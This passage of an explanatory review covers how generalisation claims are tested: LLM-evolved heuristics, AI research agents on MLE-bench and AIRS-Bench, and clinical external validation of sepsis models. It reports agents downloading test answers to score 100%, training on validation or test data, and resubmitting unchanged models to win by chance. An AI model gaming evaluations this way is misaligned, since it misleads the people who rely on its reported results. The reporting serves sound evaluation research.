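| Test problems | Best-Fit | EoH | EoH with changing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull sizes | 1.75% | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Falkenauer T, a public benchmark | 12.66% | 12.11% | 7.11% |
| Hard28, random order | 8.45% | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 40.02% | 12.45% |

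The new heuristics beat both others throughout and did no worse on familiar data. Their gain on Hard28 was small when the items came in random order and very large when the smallest came first, so it depends heavily on the kind of shift.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, limited how far the problems could change. Their search looks for the heuristic

h* = argmax over h of min score(h, x), for x within a distance ε of a training problem.

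Here score(h, x) is the score of heuristic h on problem x.

The method periodically adds the worst nearby problem it can find to its set of problems, then scores heuristics by their average performance over the enlarged set. The team trained on five Weibull problems and tested on 60 datasets, which combined each of five other distributions with 12 settings for capacity and length.

RAISE's average excess was 1.95%, compared with 3.60% without the search for difficult problems and 2.10% for Best-Fit, a simple hand-written rule. So most of the benefit came from correcting the harm from narrow training. The gain over Best-Fit was small and depended on ε. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, RAISE beat Best-Fit on these test distributions for only two of the four values of ε that the team tried.

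The paper's abstract states that existing methods "degrade by up to 19×" under shift. That figure is the ratio of EoH's excess (5.30%) to RAISE's (0.27%) on the same shifted data, so it doesn't measure how much EoH degraded. Best-Fit's excess on that data was 0.30%.

### MOSAIC's sets of specialists

Another response is to accept specialisation and evolve several heuristics with different strengths. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* (2026) lists several such methods, some of which first group problems by their features. Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, combine this with evolving problems. They divide the space of problem features into a grid and store the best heuristic found for each cell. The search then repeats these steps:

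1. Pick two heuristics that do well in distant parts of the grid.
2. Evolve problems on which one clearly beats the other, in both directions if possible.
3. Fit a small decision tree to find which features predict the winner, and add the new problems to the grid.
4. Ask a language model to explain each heuristic's strengths, then use the explanations to combine the two or to adapt a heuristic to a neglected region.

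At the end, the program selects a small set of heuristics that complement each other on separate validation problems.

The team tested MOSAIC on routing and knapsack problems, but not on bin packing. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, they trained on problems with 50 cities and tested on problems with 50, 100 and 200, with four types of layout. With GPT-5-nano and the best of five heuristics on each problem, MOSAIC produced routes 5.0% longer than optimal for 50 cities, compared with 5.5% for the best rival. For 200 cities the figures were 11.0% and 14.1%, so MOSAIC's advantage was larger than at the training size.

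Taking the best of five results is reasonable in route planning, where a user can compare finished routes. It would not work in online bin packing, because nobody can undo a choice after seeing its result. On knapsack problems with 500 items, the best of three MOSAIC heuristics did worse than a hand-written greedy rule, falling 0.177% short of the optimum compared with 0.135% for the rule. Using five heuristics reduced MOSAIC's shortfall to 0.118%.

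Evolving the problems helped only modestly. On the travelling salesman problem, keeping the original problems throughout raised the average gap from 9.57% to 10.24%, while replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised it to 13.12%.

### Starting from known solvers

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, gave a language model the code of five established solvers. The model started by refining one of them and returned to a randomly chosen solver every tenth round. They tested this method on 47 standard optimisation problems from two collections, using three language models and allowing at most 100 proposed algorithms per search. It had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of collection and model.

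This is good evidence that known solvers make the search more efficient, but weak evidence about generalisation, because the team ran a new search for each problem and did not test the resulting algorithms on other problems. In addition, the rival methods started from a simple random search, without the established solvers' code.

### Planning heuristics on unseen domains

A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and its heuristic estimates how far each state is from that goal. A poor estimate wastes time but cannot make an invalid plan count as a solution. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) ran a more demanding test by evolving heuristics on 100 tasks from ten domains, then testing them on 720 tasks from eight others.

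The best evolved heuristic solved 368 tasks, while the best of 19 hand-written ones solved 352. The evolved heuristic was a variant of FF, a well-known heuristic that solved 350. The search started from a heuristic with almost no information, and the language models were not given FF's code, so they had probably memorised the algorithm.

The lead of 16 tasks is encouraging but uncertain, because Gestrin and Seipp highlighted the evolved heuristics that did best on the test tasks. However, the hand-written heuristics gained a similar advantage from being represented by the best of 19. The evolved heuristic with the highest training score, which came from an earlier run, solved only 306 tasks. Developers could reduce the risk of choosing a weak heuristic by comparing the finished ones on a third group of domains.

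The best training scores were lower when the search started from FF than when it started from the almost uninformed heuristic. This contrasts with Huang and colleagues' results, perhaps because a single strong starting point narrows the search more than a set of five different solvers does.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

Newer language models have not yet removed the problem. When Liu and colleagues ran EoH with GPT-5-mini, the resulting heuristic averaged an excess of 4.78% on five unfamiliar distributions, compared with 1.95% for Best-Fit. In Gestrin and Seipp's experiment, more reasoning raised the share of programs that worked at the first attempt from 73% to 83%, but the working programs were about as good as those written with less reasoning.

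The choice of training problems can matter more than the choice of language model. In Ke and colleagues' route-planning tests, the small model Llama 3 8B mostly produced better heuristics with changing training problems than the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 did with fixed ones.

A newer model can also help on one task and not on another. When Gungordu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-nano in a rival method, MCTS-AHD, the gap for its best five heuristics fell from 11.1% to 6.2% on routes through 50 cities but rose from 0.18% to 0.31% on knapsack problems with 500 items.

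The best sign that stronger models help is the kernel experiment described earlier, where searches with GPT-6 Astra produced larger gains on held-out functions than searches with a group of three other models. None of the packing studies used a model of that strength, so it is unclear whether such a model, given only Weibull items, would write a rule that beats Best-Fit across all 12 datasets.

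## Testing AI agents that develop models

An AI research agent is a language model that edits and runs code to develop other models. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals on 57 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions, from a single run with a 48-hour budget.

A typical agent repeats four steps:

1. Read the task, the current training code and the results so far.
2. Edit the training code.
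3. Train a model and get its score on validation data.
4. Keep the edit if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous version.

When the agent runs out of time or attempts, it submits the version with the best validation score. More elaborate agents keep several versions and combine them or branch from them. The program around the language model, called a scaffold, controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and which version it edits next.

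### Why the reported score can be too high

Choosing the best of many validation scores inflates the winner's score, as in any search. An agent can make the comparison noisier by drawing a new random validation set for each attempt. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate, and are both right or both wrong on 95% of examples. If the agent scores them on the same 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If it scores them on different sets of 1,000, the standard error is 1.3 points, because one model may get easier examples.

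Many agents use the same validation set to guide the search and to choose the final version. A version that happens to suit that set then survives the search and is chosen at the end for the same reason.

Agents that write their own scoring code can make mistakes in it. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer. The agent's code stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to use numbers. The function then returned an error of zero whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on this score treats the model as perfect and never replaces it.

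Finally, an agent that can open the validation file can train on it.

### Separating search, selection and test data

Toledo and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents lose by submitting the wrong version of their solution. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, medal rates on MLE-bench rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when Toledo's team chose each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. This is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because nobody can choose by test score in a real competition and part of the gain comes from picking entries that scored well on the test set by chance.

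AIRA2, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built at Meta, runs eight copies of a language model in parallel, each with its own graphics processor (GPU). The copies revise and combine versions from a shared pool. The team divided each competition's labelled data once, at random, and used the same division for every attempt:

- 80% for training, which the agents can see.
- 10% for search. A separate program scores each version on these examples and tells the agents only the score.
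- 10% for selection. The system uses these examples only to choose the final version, after the search has ended.

The competition's own test set is not used until the end. The table shows AIRA2's average percentile rank on 30 MLE-bench competitions, where 100 means first place among the human entrants and 0 means last. In the second row, the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores.

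| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

When the agents used their own evaluation, they did not improve in the last 48 hours. The paper's text reports that hidden evaluation added 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the differences calculated from its results table are 15.0 and 19.7. If the errors in the two rows are independent, each difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain.

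The comparison changes several things at once, including the fixed split, the hidden labels and the separate selection data, but another result helps show which of them mattered. AIRA2 did almost as well when the team chose the final version by its search score as when they used the untouched selection data, and its test results kept improving. If the agents had been overfitting the search examples, the search score should have become a poor guide to test performance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy and inconsistent scoring had caused the decline that earlier researchers had blamed on overfitting. They add that overfitting could still appear with more computation.

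*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also keeps test data away from the agents. The team ran six agents three times each on 18 research tasks, such as improving a method for protecting privacy. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and had 100 attempts per run. The team measured improvement over the starting code as a share of the metric's full range, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% counts as 0.10.

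The average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045 across agents. These gaps are absolute differences, so they include runs where the test result was better than the validation result. The average test improvement was only 0.13 to 0.19, and for OpenEvolve, an evolutionary agent, the gap was 30% of the improvement. Agents with larger gaps did not do significantly better or worse on the test data.

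### When the answers are on the internet

Hiding the labels doesn't protect a test if an agent can download the answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on the 20 tasks of AIRS-Bench, which come from recent machine learning research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 tasks, but the team then read the code of every solution and found problems with five of those 11.

In one run on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset and built a table matching the test questions to their answers. It scored 100%, compared with a published best of 78%. On a pronoun-resolution task, every run that beat the record had trained on a public file that was the benchmark's test set. For code generation, the agent used a pretrained model that had probably seen the test problems. On the last two tasks, it started from models already trained to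 compare pairs of sentences, which is close to what the tasks required. This broke no rules, but the agent's own training method contributed little to its success.

The other six results had no such problems. Five came from models trained from scratch, four on molecular properties and one on demand for shared rides. But the count of 11 uses the best run on each task. On one molecular task, the best run had an error of 4.4, below the published 5.8, but the average of four runs was 6.8. A tester should therefore repeat the whole search, report the average and read the winning code before accepting a record.

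### Why a short description limits overfitting

An agent can overfit to a validation set only if information about that set reaches the final model. Bertran and colleagues used this to bound how far a validation score can be from the model's true performance.

Suppose that the validation data can influence the final model only through a message, and that there are M possible messages, fixed in advance. Each message leads to one model, so at most M models are possible. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality states that the validation error R̂ on n examples differs from the true error R by more than ε with a probability of at most

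2 exp(−2nε²).

Adding this probability over all M models and setting the total to δ gives a bound that holds for every model at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

|R̂ − R| ≤ √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

The margin depends on the logarithm of M, so it grows slowly as the number of possible messages rises.

To keep M small, Bertran and colleagues used the one-bit version of the Ladder mentioned earlier, which reveals only whether each submission beat the best so far. The developer fixes two limits in advance, on the number of submissions and the number of improvements. With limits of 50 and 7, the calculation runs as follows:

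1. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 must lie among the remaining 49 places, so there are at most C(49, j − 1) possible records of feedback.
2. To be 95% sure of all seven margins together, allow each a failure probability of 0.05/7. Then 2/δ is 280.
3. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin at the first improvement, where M = 1, is √(ln(280)/10,000), or about 2.4 percentage points.
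4. At the seventh improvement, M = C(49, 6) = 13,983,816, and the margin is √(ln(280 × 13,983,816)/10,000), or about 4.7 points.

Having 14 million possible models instead of one therefore only doubles the margin.

A more exact inequality gives narrower margins when accuracy is far from 50%. For the last CIFAR-10 model, which had a validation accuracy of 93.9%, the interval runs from 2.5 points below to 2.0 points above. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy and accuracy on separate holdout data differed by at most 1.9 points.

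Across eight tasks, agents given one-bit feedback did as well on holdout data as agents given full scores, or slightly better. The tasks included classifying images, training language models and predicting which answers people prefer.

### Reproducing a model from a 32-token summary

Agents that see full scores receive far more than one bit per attempt, so the Ladder's bound does not cover them. Bertran and colleagues tested whether such agents' successful strategies were nevertheless simple. All the agents in the experiment used Claude Opus:

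1. An explorer searched for a good model, seeing the full validation score after each attempt.
2. At every improvement, another agent read the record of the search and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens.
3. A fresh agent received the summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It trained a model from the summary.

The fresh agent matched the explorer on 38 of 41 improvements. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out important details. In a separate test on language modelling, the explorer made about 30 unusual design choices. Performance held steady when the team cut the summary to 16 tokens, but dropped sharply at eight.

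This is good evidence that the agents had mostly found general strategies, such as a better optimiser or batch size. Details of individual validation examples would not fit in so few tokens, and the fresh agent could not have used them anyway.

The standard for a match was loose, however. The fresh model passed if the explorer's result was no more than 5% better in relative terms. On a task where the explorer reaches 94% accuracy, a model with 90% would pass despite making two-thirds more errors. Fresh agents with no summary scored 79.2% on a task using census data and 91.1% on one using film reviews. The best models in the Ladder experiment reached about 82% and 94% on these tasks, so an empty summary would probably have passed too. But the summaries clearly helped on a synthetic gene-expression task, where agents with no summary averaged 62%, compared with about 75% for the best model.

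The formal bound is also weak for this test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 percentage points for a 32-token summary. The bound applies only to the fresh agent's model, while the one-bit Ladder gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the method fail. They told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and let them open the validation data. On several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation examples. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, which the team counted as overfitting.

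Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 points and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce is therefore a useful warning sign, but its reliability depends on how common overfitting is. If only 5% of an agent's models were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of the warnings would be false alarms. The method would also miss milder overfitting, because a validation score that is 2% too high can pass a 5% threshold.

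None of this applies to distribution shift, because the bound assumes that the training, validation and holdout data come from the same distribution, as they did in these experiments. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a fresh agent's model will rely on the grass just as the explorer's model did, and will reproduce its score. The argument also assumes that the language model did not memorise the validation data during training.

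### Agents that reduce alignment failures

A stronger test tries the agent's method on new benchmarks and new models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied this test to agents that used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

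The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per behaviour. For each benchmark, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score − starting score)/(1 − starting score),

and combined the shares by their geometric mean. If a method achieves 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the geometric mean is zero, while an ordinary average would be 53%. An agent therefore cannot win by fixing only the easy benchmarks.

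For each behaviour, the table shows the best combined score and the benchmark that the agents never saw. The last column gives the size of the larger model on which the team repeated the training.

| Behaviour | Improvement achieved | Held-out benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text games | 2× |
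| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2× |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen type of disguise | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violations | 57% | Cases under a data protection law left out of the search | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark used in the search | 4.7× |
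| Unsupported claims | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7× |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | Conversations built on false premises | 2× |

The percentages are somewhat too high, because each is the best of up to about 220 methods. The held-out results are better evidence. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. But the held-out tests varied in difficulty. The power-seeking test used different games from a familiar benchmark, while the test for hidden instructions moved from ordinary text to an agent using tools. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise.

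Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it became a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents situations and talks to the model under test. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every combination of behaviour and conversation length. This is the cleanest result in the study, because the team had not used Petri to select the methods.

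The methods also worked on the larger models, four of which came from a different model family from the original. The team reran the training program on each larger model, so the results show that the procedure transfers, not the trained weights. The gains in the main comparison may be slightly inflated because it used the same held-out benchmark that the team had used to help choose the method, but the larger models also did better in the Petri audits.

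The fixes probably made the models worse at following instructions, but the study's check was too weak to detect this. A method failed the check only if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With 200 test prompts, a drop in instruction-following had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Accuracy at following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

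A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. One such attempt reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the methods the team reported involved cheating.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The trained version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was optimising the Petri score, so the result does not show whether the improvement carries over to another test.

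### Do scaffolds transfer?

A scaffold that a developer or an automated search has improved on one benchmark with one language model may not improve results on other benchmarks or with other models. The choice of scaffold clearly affects results on MLE-bench. With the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 24 hours per competition, the average percentile rank was 39.5 for AIRA-dojo, an earlier agent, and 69.6 for FM-Agent 2.0. Hardware also affects results. AIRA2 scored 71.8 with eight GPUs but 56.8 with one, lower than FM-Agent 2.0, also with one GPU.

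When Hambardzumyan and colleagues switched AIRA2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its rank rose from 71.8 to 81.5. This shows that AIRA2 benefits from a better language model, but not that its scaffold is still worth having, since a simpler one might have improved by as much. They did test whether the benefit of using several copies carries over. For N copies running for t hours, they fitted the curve

P = 100g/(g + 1), where g = α log₁₀(γt + 1) log₁₀(βN + 1),

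to the percentile ranks with Gemini 3.0. They kept the fitted value of β, which controls the benefit of extra copies, and refitted the other two constants using Gemini 3.1 runs with one or two copies. The curve then predicted the results for eight copies with a typical error of 3.6 points. According to the two curves, going from one copy to eight adds about 16 points after 24 hours with Gemini 3.0 and 13 with Gemini 3.1. So most of this gain survived, though between two closely related models.

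AIRA-dojo had been the best open-source agent on MLE-bench, but an agent from the same project did poorly on *FML-bench*. Zou and colleagues found that it won least often against the other agents and tied for the lowest average improvement (0.132). A simple agent that kept only edits that raised the validation score averaged 0.192, almost the same as the most elaborate agent (0.193). The cause of the poor result is unclear because the language model had changed along with the benchmark, and the team had replaced every agent's code editor and removed other parts.

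Zou and colleagues used their findings to design a new scaffold, which starts with the simple strategy and explores more widely when progress stops. It averaged 0.208, the highest of all. They tested it on the same 18 tasks that had led them to the idea, so its small lead needs confirming on new tasks.

People designed all of these scaffolds. The DiscoGen experiment described earlier comes closer to automatic design, because one language model rewrote another's prompt. The rewriting helped less in new areas of machine learning, and the experiment used only one model to carry out the tasks.

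To test an automatically designed scaffold, a developer should freeze it and compare it with a simple one on new benchmarks, using language models from several companies and giving both scaffolds the same computing budget. The developer should report the difference between the two scaffolds' scores for each pairing of model and benchmark. For example, if the designed scaffold scores 60% and the simple one 50% with the original model, and they score 72% and 70% with a newer one, the designed scaffold's score has risen by 12 points but its advantage has fallen from 10 points to 2.

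## Testing a model where it will be used

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or period not used in its development. In the strictest version, an independent team runs the test, and nobody adjusts the model's weights, preprocessing or alarm threshold to suit the new site. Holding out one site from an existing dataset is a weaker test, because the developer still decides which examples to include and what counts as a correct label.

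Some of the best-documented cases come from medical studies. Most of these studies report the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

### A pneumonia detector at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the detector described earlier that learned to identify hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table shows the AUROC on new patients.

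| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH appeared to perform excellently on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it did no better than a model trained only on that hospital's images. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled set. Scoring the two hospitals separately would have exposed the problem without any outside data.

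To check this explanation, the team built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test set from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was much more common at one hospital, the model's score rose on the pooled test set but not in Indiana.

The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Some of the differences between hospitals may come from the labels, since people labelled the Indiana images and software labelled most of the others.

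### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018, Epic, which sells medical records software, released a model that alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

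Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

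Part of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team accepts that Epic's analysis is correct on its own terms, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order can raise the model's measured accuracy without helping anyone.

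A test at one health system doesn't show how well a model will perform at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that external tests of the Epic sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

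### The revised Epic model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can fine-tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. At each site, they set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

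| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But a hospital could not rely on another's threshold. With MetroHealth's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

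A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee more reliable alerts either. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but Oregon's alerts were more often right because sepsis was over three times as common there, the same effect as in the earlier flu example.

The exclusions in the last column also affect the results. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the team left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model flagged 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

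Whether the test counts patients or individual scores matters even more. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. At MetroHealth, 20% of flagged patients developed sepsis during their stay, but only 2% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

In a 2026 TechTarget article by Vaidya, an Epic spokesperson describes the current model as "independently validated across four health systems". That is accurate, but all four had first fine-tuned the model on their own patients. The validation study therefore supports Epic's procedure for adapting the model to a hospital, but doesn't show how well the model would work without fine-tuning.

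### A sepsis model that held up elsewhere

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a neural network trained on patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives AUROCs of 0.882 for held-out Duke patients and 0.943 for later Duke patients. The model therefore kept its ability to rank patients by risk in a different state, type of hospital and period, which included the COVID-19 pandemic.

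### From past records to everyday use

All the results on Sepsis Watch at Summa Health come from past records. A hospital can introduce a model in four stages, each revealing something the previous one cannot.

1. **Past data.** The tester runs the frozen model on old records and compares its predictions with what happened. This is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but old records may include corrections and late entries that staff did not have at the time.
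2. **Silent trial.** The model runs on live data beside current practice, and its scores do not affect care. This reveals missing or delayed inputs and the real number of alerts per shift. Valan and colleagues recommend that clinicians check flagged patients at this stage, before the hospital settles on a threshold.
3. **Limited use.** A few wards receive the alerts. The hospital can now learn whether staff respond to them and, by comparing similar wards or assigning them at random, whether patients do better.
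4. **Continued monitoring.** After the full introduction, the hospital keeps measuring accuracy, which can reveal changes in patients, equipment or practice that occur after a short trial.

A pilot can succeed technically without showing any benefit to patients. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot at Duke. This review also credits the system with improving treatment, but the treatment figures it gives come from before the pilot. The original account, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, states that it contains no data on clinical impact.

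Once staff act on alerts, accuracy becomes harder to measure, and the model can look worse or better than it is. If a model flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents it in 30, the alerts will appear to be only 70% correct. But an alert can also prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, which are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so a false alarm may be recorded as a true case.

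This problem affected the test of Epic's second version, because the hospitals were already using its alerts while the old version ran silently. The researchers would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the bias was small.

A model's performance can differ between datasets even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on its original test data but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. Collection of the second set continued for almost a year longer, but the two collection periods overlapped, so time may not be the only cause of the difference.

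Monitoring needs enough cases to detect a decline. MetroHealth recorded about 146 sepsis cases a month during the Epic study. With that many cases, an estimate that the model catches 60% of them has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a 5-point fall in one month's results could be due to chance. Six months of data would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

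Correct labels often arrive late or cost too much to collect, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy at a new site from the unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs.

One method uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The tester finds a threshold t that makes the share of validation examples with confidence above t equal to the model's validation accuracy. The estimate for the new site is then

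estimated accuracy = share of new examples with confidence above t.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on its validation set, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of those examples. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 78% of the examples from the new site, its estimated accuracy there is 78%.

Another method estimates accuracy on new data without labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where models' accuracy on ordinary and shifted data follows a line, their rate of agreement often follows the same line. If agreement fits the example line used earlier, a model with 95% accuracy on ordinary data should have about 87.4% accuracy on the new data.

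*ODP Bench* compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The confidence threshold was effective on 19 datasets and agreement on 20. The table shows some of their successes and failures.

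| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2, the replication | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CelebA, worst subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

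On the chest X-rays and the tissue images, choosing the model with the best agreement estimate would tend to select a worse model. Shortcuts are a likely cause. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, most blond people in the training data are women, and models confidently misclassify blond men as not blond. When the researchers tested each PACS object category separately, where no strong shortcut defined the groups, the estimates worked again.

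A high rank correlation shows that the estimates put models in roughly the right order, but a hospital with one model needs to know its actual accuracy. No label-free method can detect pure concept shift. If doctors start to diagnose a condition more strictly while the X-rays stay the same, the model's outputs and every estimate based on them also stay the same, even though the model's accuracy has changed.

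A falling accuracy estimate is a useful warning, but a steady one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Labelling a random sample is safer. For a model with 85% accuracy, 400 labelled examples give a margin of error of 3.5 points.

### Nine questions about a claim of generalisation

A reader can judge someone else's claim that a model generalises by asking:

1. Did the testers state in advance where the model should work, for whom, and what result would count as success?
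2. What did they freeze, and when? Freezing the weights but choosing a new threshold on the test data is only a partial test.
3. Who chose the test data? A developer may pick a convenient site, even without meaning to.
4. How many domains does the test cover? Thousands of patients at one hospital are still one hospital.
5. How did the testers choose the reported model, and how many others did they try?
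6. Does the model beat a simple baseline, such as plain training, random search or a hand-written rule?
7. What was the result in the worst domain or subgroup?
8. Did anyone check for test items, near copies or the whole test domain in the training data?
9. What exactly was the test setup, including tools, memory, number of attempts, computing budget, exclusions and the unit that the score counts?

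### Two test setups for ARC-AGI-3

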